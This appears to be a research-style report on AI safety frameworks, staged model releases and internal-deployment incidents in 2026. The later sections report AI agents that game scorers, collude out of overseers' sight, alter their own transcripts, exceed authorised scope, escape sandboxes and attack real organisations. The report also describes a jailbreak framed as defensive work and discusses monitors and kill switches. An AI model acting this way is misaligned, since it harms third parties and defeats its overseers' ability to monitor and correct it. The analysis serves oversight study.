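Developers grade their own models, and they lose money when a model fails. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers Google's new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Outsiders do take part in some evaluations. AISI and METR tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, for example, and Anthropic's policy has a section on external review. But the company still decides what the outside testers' evidence means.

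A dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows the difference. thezvi cites a METR report estimating that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. He argues that Anthropic therefore could not be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. METR's estimate concerned a more advanced internal model, so it doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold. But under the "cannot rule out" rule, Anthropic would need evidence that it had not.

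Critics also find the thresholds vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the High level in cybersecurity depends on a model "automating" attacks, although AI might greatly help human attackers before it automates anything. It adds that nobody can tell how much assurance would make the safeguards sufficient. Anthropic conceded part of this when it rewrote its policy in 2026, saying that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold. It blamed the immature science of evaluation. Thresholds set as exact scores could become outdated. OpenAI has had to retire tests because its models nearly mastered them, so a score fixed in 2023 might refer to a test that no longer distinguishes one model from another.

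The more damaging complaint is that companies revise thresholds as their models approach them. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed the release only of models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version allows the release of a model rated High if it has sufficient safeguards. It also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later, so the field had not agreed that the danger was minor.

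In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, and that it was applying tougher safeguards than before. Revising the rules can be reasonable, since the people who wrote them in 2023 had never seen a model like Astra. Outsiders could judge the changes more easily if OpenAI assessed its next model under both the old and new rules and published any differences in the results.

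In its original policy, also from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The 2026 version dropped that promise, and Anthropic would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

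The argument may be correct, but following it makes the effect of a threshold harder to predict. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, someone who knew a model's abilities and the state of its safeguards could work out whether the company had to stop. Under the current policy, that person would also need to know how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic believes it is.

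## How were the frontier models of 2026 released in stages, and what did the stages reveal?

In 2026 developers judged several models to be at or near a dangerous threshold, and released nearly all of them in some form. The launches differed mainly in who could use a model first and which safeguards applied to whom. The dates below for the autumn models come largely from TecAdmin (2026), a technology site that collected them from the companies' pages, and from AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

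| Model | First access | Wider access | What developers learned or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, a small group of partners | several hundred organisations, never the public | Anthropic built stronger safeguards for its next model |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June, the public | withdrawn on 12 June, back on 1 July | a new filter against a reported bypass |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, approved cyber defenders | withdrawn on 12 June, back for some US organisations from 26 June | closer testing with the US government |
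| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, about 20 partners | 9 July, the public | more safeguard testing, stricter account security for cyber users |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, selected organisations | paying users over the following days | OpenAI's main cybersecurity findings came before launch |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, a restricted group | 13 October | access widened after 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | late October, cyber defenders | 10 November | access widened after about two weeks |
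| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November, the public | the same day | fewer blocks on harmless requests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November, verified organisations | none yet | formal verification programmes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November, paying users and software developers | not yet in ordinary ChatGPT conversations | followed GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had held back |

TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* describes how access to Mythos Preview grew from a small group to several hundred organisations concerned with infrastructure. Since then, every restricted stage that ended in a general release has lasted about three weeks or less. Google added another model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November.

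### One model with two sets of safeguards

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it hoped to offer the same level of ability to everyone once it could reliably prevent misuse. Nine weeks later it launched a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had cybersecurity safeguards and was available to any customer. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model without those safeguards, available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders and companies that run important infrastructure.

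Fable's safeguards relied heavily on classifiers. If a classifier detected cybersecurity work, or most kinds of biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic made the biology classifier this broad partly because its newest models had a skill it hadn't explicitly trained. On a virus-shell test similar to OpenAI's, they did better than systems built specially for work on proteins. The skill is useful in gene therapy, but it could help someone design a dangerous virus.

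Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, which is one reason it set the filters conservatively, so that a user who got just past them would usually reach only harmless material.

### The order of 12 June

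Three days after the launch, the US government sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

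The letter did not specify the government's concern. Anthropic believed the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Fable identified several, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi points out that a request for defensive work can get a model to do much of the work an attacker needs, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

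Anthropic then ran the kind of control missing from the mathematics results. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration attack. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

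The comparison is good evidence that the demonstration was harmless, but weaker evidence that the bypass itself was, because the flaws were simple and an easy task doesn't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Someone who used the same request on a much harder program might have gotten something only Fable could produce. A better test would have been to try the bypass on flaws that Opus 4.8 couldn't find, but Anthropic's post doesn't describe one.

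Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8, one of the eight models that could produce the demonstration attack. On Anthropic's own evidence, the change did little to hinder attackers and made the product somewhat worse for programmers.

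The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see how 19 days without Fable protected anyone. But the government hasn't published its reasons, and it may have had information that Anthropic lacked.

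Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since started drafting one. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many different harmful tasks does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
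- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

Riegler and colleagues report that the draft scale runs from 0 to 4, and that a jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool can do the same thing in a reasonable time. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon demonstration would score 0. The scale would be more persuasive if a body other than the companies decided the final scores.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power. The government could then object before a model had millions of users.

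### GPT-5.6 and the approved partners

OpenAI had a new family of models ready while Fable was still offline. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would have access at first. Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. OpenAI did not publish a list of the partners, but wrote that it had told the government who was taking part. NDTV Profit reported that there were 20 partners and that the government had approved their names. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* says the government selected them.

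Officials were still working out the rules for such arrangements. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It has three main parts:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
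2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

Austin and Barsky (2026), two lawyers who analysed the order, call the order a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off approach. Its section on frontier models states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, but the Commerce Department used its separate power over exports ten days later. OpenAI received the request for a preview soon after the government had forced a competitor to switch off its best models. OpenAI could legally have refused under the framework, but that would probably have been unwise. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* reports that the public release on 9 July also waited for approval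 from the Commerce Department, in coordination with the White House.

OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It went along with the process because it thought doing so was the surest way to reach a general release within weeks.

In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol, the largest of OpenAI's three models, found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing the model in phases.

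OpenAI used the preview partly to learn how often GPT-5.6's safeguards would interrupt legitimate work. When a classifier flagged a risky answer, the system could pause while a larger model reviewed the conversation.

Approved partners are a good sample for that question. Suppose they sent 100,000 independent requests and the filters wrongly blocked 1% of them. OpenAI would have 1,000 mistakes to study and could estimate the error rate with a 95% margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points. But it would learn very little from those requests about how criminals would attack the filters.

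OpenAI continued to test the model's resistance to attack during the preview, using its own systems and outside experts. This testing didn't depend on partners having early access, although delaying the public release gave testers more time. The published figures don't show how much the extra time added. In the system card for the preview, OpenAI reported automated searches for universal jailbreaks equivalent to over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100 chip. The card for the public release has the same figure.

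Some conditions were stricter by July. IT Brief UK reports that users in OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders would need hardware-backed passkeys to keep access to its most cyber-focused models, and that OpenAI was limiting access for high-risk organisations and countries. OpenAI could have thought of these sensible precautions without a preview. It may also have adjusted its filters after hearing from the partners, but on the published evidence the 13 days mostly delayed access.

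### The model OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra did not reach even a first group of outside users. OpenAI announced in late September that it had held the model back. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done (quoted in Bloomberg, 2026).

These problems concern what a model tends to do, not what it can do, so a capability threshold might not have detected them. They are worse together because if a model exceeds its permission and also describes its work inaccurately, the user may not know that anything happened and may miss the chance to undo the damage.

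Most of the precautions developers took in 2026 added safeguards or limited access. In this case, OpenAI kept a finished model off the market because of test results, without a government order. It withheld only the most capable model in the family. TecAdmin mentions two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, that customers could use.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, less than two months later. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had used the interval to establish stronger safeguards. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the delay achieved, because OpenAI's public explanation for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra included no measurement. If OpenAI had said, for example, that the model exceeded its permissions in 8% of internal tests and that the company would accept at most 2%, anyone could have asked for the same figure for GPT-6.2 Astra.

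Holding back an update also leaves people using the previous version, in this case GPT-6 Astra, which had attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of AISI's simulated runs. If GPT-6.1 was worse in this respect, holding it back reduced the risk. If it was better but still not good enough, the decision left customers with the model more prone to such attacks for another two months. OpenAI's explanation compared GPT-6.1 with what the company wanted, not with GPT-6, so either could be true.

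The company also had commercial reasons to hurry. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and was days away from going public.

### Which stages produced evidence?

A stage provides useful evidence if the developer learns something from it that private testing could not show, early enough to affect a decision. By that standard, developers learned the most about safeguards from the widest release. Customers used Fable 5 for all kinds of work, so Anthropic could see how often its filters interrupted them. Anthropic required businesses to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly so its staff could study new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. A vetted group of users would have produced fewer of these jailbreaks and attacks.

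Learning this way is dangerous if the first serious failure could be catastrophic. It was more defensible for Fable because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers, could change the filters within days, and had shown in June that it could switch the model off in an evening.

Mythos Preview's restricted stage instead let partners look for flaws in important software, and Anthropic reports that they secured some of it. The restriction also gave Anthropic's staff nine weeks to build the safeguards that Fable needed, which came mostly from the company's own work.

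The suspension of Fable and Mythos 5 added much less. Anthropic and CAISI learned about the bypass and the new filter, but they could have run the same tests while customers kept using the models. The reason to switch a model off during such tests is that someone might exploit the weakness in the meantime. This is a strong reason if the jailbreak is universal, but a weak one if people can get the same results from other public models without a jailbreak.

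### How much time does restriction buy?

Restricted access can give defenders a head start. They use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. The length of the head start is

H = A − D

where D is the date defenders get the model and A is the earliest date attackers get a comparable ability from any source. The developer controls D and only one of the routes to A. For Mythos Preview, which defenders first received on 7 April, three possible dates for A are:

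| Route to a comparable ability | Date | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| another company's model | by 30 April | 23 days |
| Anthropic's own public release, if its safeguards failed | 9 June | 63 days |
| a model with open weights | about 7 August | 122 days |

The first date comes from a result that Riegler and colleagues cite. On 30 April AISI reported that another company's model had scored 71.4% on its expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The other model also finished the 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview. Differences this small could be due to chance. But the other company may also have safeguards, so attackers didn't necessarily have this ability in April, which makes 23 days a pessimistic figure.

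The last date assumes that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates. Attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model on their own computers, so that date may be the latest a developer can plan around. The estimate is for models in general, and the lag in hacking ability could be longer or shorter.

Whether these head starts are long enough depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose an organisation needs 30 days to search its software with a new model and another 60 to fix what it finds and install the repairs. A head start of 122 days leaves it about a month to spare. With 63 days, it has finished the search but is only about halfway through the repair period, and with 23 days, it is still searching.

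The government's testing period can shorten the head start. If officials used all 30 days allowed by the executive order before any other partner had access, and open-weight developers kept the same pace, defenders outside the government would have 92 days instead of 122. But restricting a model may also slow its competitors. Some companies train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, which they can't do without being able to query the stronger model. Anthropic gave Fable a filter against distillation.

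By November the gap between restricted and general access looked very small. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had limited its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted teams, then put models with comparable hacking ability on open sale two weeks later. It concluded that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as the banks' own defenders.

However, members of the public don't get the same help as vetted teams, even if the underlying models are equally capable. TecAdmin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra launched with tighter safeguards, which OpenAI says also block some legitimate security work. With its normal safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra completed very few of the tasks that it could do for approved defenders. The vetted teams' head start is therefore two weeks only if the safeguards fail. If the safeguards hold, it lasts until a rival or an open-weight model catches up.

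### Who chooses the first users, and what do the others lose?

According to TechCentral, Sam Altman accepted the case for testing GPT-5.6 before its release, saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The government may know things a company doesn't, such as which customer is a front for a foreign intelligence service or which water company is under attack. A company choosing alone may favour its largest customers, and would be unlikely to put a rural hospital first on commercial grounds. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get help with cybersecurity, including access to these models where appropriate.

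It isn't clear that the government did so either, because nobody outside the process knows who the 20 partners were. A short, secret list also lets officials reward or punish companies. TechCentral reported that Anthropic was in a legal and regulatory battle with the government in June, so the Commerce Department was deciding which customers could use the product of a company the government was fighting. This doesn't prove a bad motive, but one is hard to rule out because the order gave no reasons.

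The news site Forkast argues that the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI unequally, because it allowed the public release of GPT-5.6 even though AISI's findings suggested that the model's jailbreaks might be more severe than Fable's. Forkast does not provide enough evidence for this comparison, which would be easier to settle if someone had scored both sets of jailbreaks on one published scale.

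Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described his department's work as an effort to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In practice, American companies faced an approval process in the summer of 2026, although the executive order had described a voluntary one. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the lack of a set process the biggest lesson of the episode. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear procedures and technical grounds. Such a law would also address most of Altman's complaint if it let officials set the safety conditions and let companies choose among the customers who met them.

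Defenders who aren't on the list lose time, which matters most when a model is better at defence than attack. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be such a model. In the system card for the public release, it argued that broad access would let defenders fix weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and warned that this opportunity might narrow as models got better at attacking. By that reasoning, the 13-day delay in July hurt defenders more than the same delay would with a later model that was equally good at attack and defence.

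Foreign defenders have more to lose, because the government at first allowed Mythos 5 back only for US organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners at the end of June. Much software is used worldwide, so a flaw that a German or Japanese team would have found can remain unpatched on American computers too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company with such controls could have kept Fable available to Americans in June, though it would have had to collect much more information about its customers.

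Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos 5.2 may be the best so far. Organisations can qualify through verification programmes for cybersecurity or life sciences, and some business customers can use the model through a security product. Anyone can apply, which wasn't possible when GPT-5.6 was limited to 20 partners, but small organisations with no security staff may still struggle to qualify.

### Is the model the right thing to restrict?

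In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler and colleagues argue that governments were controlling the wrong thing. An attacker uses a system made up of a model, a harness, prompts and sometimes a collection of known attacks, so restricting the model limits one part of it. They see the June order as an example, because the Amazon report described what Fable did when prompted in a particular way to do a particular task, and the government responded by removing the whole model.

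Their best evidence that other parts matter comes from AgentFlow, a project that used an open-weight model and had a program search for better harnesses. The system found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. Two were critical because they let an attacker escape the browser's protective sandbox. The search took a week on 192 chips, or about 32,000 chip-hours, which a criminal group or a state could afford. None of the restrictions on Mythos or GPT-5.6 would have prevented this search.

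Riegler and colleagues agree that restrictions can delay attacks, but think this holds only for particular attacks on particular products, since comparable abilities had already spread to other models. They also accept that most criminals can't build a good harness, but answer that the policy is aimed mainly at governments and organised groups, which can. Once somebody publishes a good harness, unskilled attackers can use it as well.

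Riegler and colleagues' case is weaker for the most capable models. A good harness can lift a weak model a long way, but it may lift a strong model further. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so a state with an excellent harness would still gain a great deal from the better model. They don't claim that harnesses matter more than models, and they consider restrictions necessary. They admit that the elicitation gap is the best argument for restrictions. A developer that can't tell how much more others will get out of its model has good reason to limit access to it.

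They want whoever assembles a system to be responsible for testing it, since that party controls the harness and can foresee what it will do. European law has no clear category for such a party. Under European Commission guidance, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the provider's duties only if the changes use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Building a harness uses none, so a company could greatly increase a model's hacking ability without reaching that threshold.

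The developer would keep some duties under their proposal. It would publish each capability score as a lower bound, with the prompts, tools and budget used to obtain it, and continue to monitor any model running on its own servers. If it planned to release the weights, it would have to do its elicitation beforehand, while it could still decide against the release.

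## What protection is needed while a model is used only inside the company?

The staged launches of 2026 controlled which outsiders could use a model, but the developer's own staff had it first. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay, Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, six weeks before outside partners received access. A company knows least about a model when internal use begins, yet it may already be letting the model write code and run experiments, all before a safety check at public release.

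### Risks that begin before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* raised this objection in January 2025. Testing a product just before it goes on sale works well for cars and toys, because the main danger is to the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, in at least three ways that don't depend on a release:

- Someone steals the weights and uses the model without the company's safeguards.
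- An employee misuses the model.
- An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own, pursues a goal nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers.

A company can stop public misuse of a model by closing its API and internal misuse by revoking staff access, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the weights exist. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, have strong security ready, and test for dangerous abilities before many employees use it. It also wants them to tell the public about dangerous abilities in unreleased models and to protect whistleblowers. METR still considers tests before release necessary because they can prevent many kinds of public misuse.

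By May 2026 METR had evidence about the third risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models for a report on agents used inside the companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says the report documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some faked results or tried to hide what they had done. The 44 cases can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted, but they show that the problem wasn't confined to one developer.

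Internal use can also reveal problems while few people have access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's experience using a model built to work for very long periods, the same one that disproved Erdős's geometry conjecture. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. The company's existing tests had missed this behaviour.

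OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews all the steps of a task together, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something no one would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. The replay covered only kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones. OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and disclosed a much worse failure the next day.

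### The breach of Hugging Face

TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity problems. They exchanged about 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the open-source AI platform. OpenAI had believed that each agent was working alone and offline, because it had enabled neither internet access nor communication between agents.

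These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR's team found instead that the agents were trying to learn how to trick the automatic scorer, and that the attack became part of that research, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Some of the problems were impossible, so an agent could get credit for them only by cheating.

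The two motives need different remedies. Protecting the answers better would stop agents that want to copy them, but not agents looking for weaknesses in the scorer. Removing impossible problems would reduce the pressure to cheat, though a company can't always tell beforehand which problems are impossible for its newest model.

The agents also found ways to alter or delete their own transcripts, so the investigators couldn't assume the records were complete. Reading the messages and files alone, at one minute each, would take one person about 29 working weeks. The team therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the data, although Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected any. The number of messages is easier to check than an explanation of why the agents sent them, so the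 findings on scale are more trustworthy than those on motive.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage is her impression, not a measurement. The agents seem to have been pursuing good test scores, which is very different from seeking power. But OpenAI had planned for agents working separately, and its precautions failed when hundreds worked together.

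### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest dated from April.

The test machines had a live internet connection, though Anthropic had believed they were offline and had told the models so in its prompts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that neither it nor Irregular, the outside company running the tests, had known about the mistake. The models had been told to break into fictional companies, and they generally treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

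Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic considered the breaches closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, and said that none of the models had tried to escape or pursued goals of their own. That is a fair description of the cause, but the models behaved differently once they saw signs that a target was real. The research model stopped when it concluded that the system had nothing to do with the exercise. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was probably real, in some cases reasoning that the company must still be part of the test. Correct network settings would have prevented both intrusions, but when the settings were wrong, a model that reliably stopped on noticing a real target would have limited the damage.

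Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reading transcripts on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Evidence of the earliest incident had therefore been in Anthropic's records for months. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

Spot checks might easily have missed the problem. It appeared in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 10,000 would have had only a 36% chance of including any of them. Anthropic has promised to monitor transcripts more closely and to check its testing partners' systems more strictly.

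### What the companies paused

Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of internet access. OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a second step. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous: large training runs and staff use of frontier models. Some other runs in which models could use tools had no such monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol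 can use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

In September, a research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the new monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

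In November OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room. A research job must get permission from it before a model can produce more output, so the company can stop the job even if the job's own software fails to stop it. Output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests.

The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. OpenAI's August rules aim for an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system bringing up suspicious activity, and give staff another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they should pause the work. A case that used the full time would take

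30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 1 hour

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor can also trigger a stop without human approval, which would be much faster. But this will interrupt more harmless jobs, and OpenAI has to decide how many interruptions it will accept.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

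### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into stages and requires a safety review before it can move from one to the next:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| research | researchers train and test it in sandboxes, which are closed-off computer environments without live internet access | isolation and monitoring, because its alignment is least certain |
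| internal deployment | employees use it for practical work | alignment, limits built into the system, and monitoring |
| external deployment | outside people and organisations use it | mainly alignment and limits built into the system |

OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards to judge whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. A model can need new protections at the second stage even if its weights haven't changed, because employees may connect it to the wider internet, Slack conversations, code and company infrastructure. IT之家 reports that the risks OpenAI watches for at this stage include data leaks and attempts to bypass restrictions.

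The first review takes place before staff use the model, much as METR recommended in 2025. But it comes too late to prevent failures like those of July and September, which happened while OpenAI was still testing or training the models. For the research stage, OpenAI relies on stronger isolation. It has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from, so that its engineers can find gaps before a model in training does. This is a better test than checking whether the network settings look right, although a new model may find a route that the older ones missed.

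The company still decides whether a model passes. OpenAI says that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out why a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to justify their decisions, including those about internal use. A safety case requires the developer to argue that the system is safe, whereas an ordinary test lets the developer proceed as long as nobody finds a problem.

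Here is an invented, very short safety case for a cybersecurity test:

- *Claim:* the model can't affect any real computer during this test.
- *Evidence:* engineers tried to connect to the internet from the test machines and failed, and a strong model spent a week trying to get out without success.
- *Assumption:* the machines in the real test have the same settings as the ones the engineers checked, and the new model isn't much better at escaping than the one that tried.

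Writing down the assumption gives someone a reason to check it. If Anthropic had made a case like this, the first half of the assumption would have been the weak point, and trying to connect from the actual test machines could have exposed the mistake. The second half is harder to check, because a developer is often testing a new model to find out how much better it is.

A safety case also has to show whether its safeguards could fail together. Suppose that a model gets out of its sandbox in 1% of runs, and that a monitor misses 10% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is

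0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1%

If every model that escapes can also alter the record the monitor reads, the monitor may miss all of the escapes. If it does, the chance of an undetected escape is 1%, ten times higher, even though each safeguard performs just as well in its own tests. This dependence is a realistic concern because the agents in the July incident had found ways to alter their transcripts.

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can change them, which would help keep the two failures independent. They also recommend measuring how often a model recognises a test and setting levels that would block further progress. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

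At that point, OpenAI held that developers should work towards having a safety case for training, but it did not yet make one a firm condition for continuing. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of ability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wasn't sure the proposals would be enough, but thought fully carrying them out would be a vast improvement.

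Six weeks later, OpenAI had a rule that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). The rule covers the stage at which the July and September failures occurred. Its value depends on how demanding the approval is. Given the difficulties OpenAI described in September, these safety cases are probably much less rigorous than those for aircraft.

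### Should the strongest models stay inside?

In *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some people in and around the companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Because the sources weren't a random sample, the report is good evidence that the debate exists but not of how many employees hold each view.

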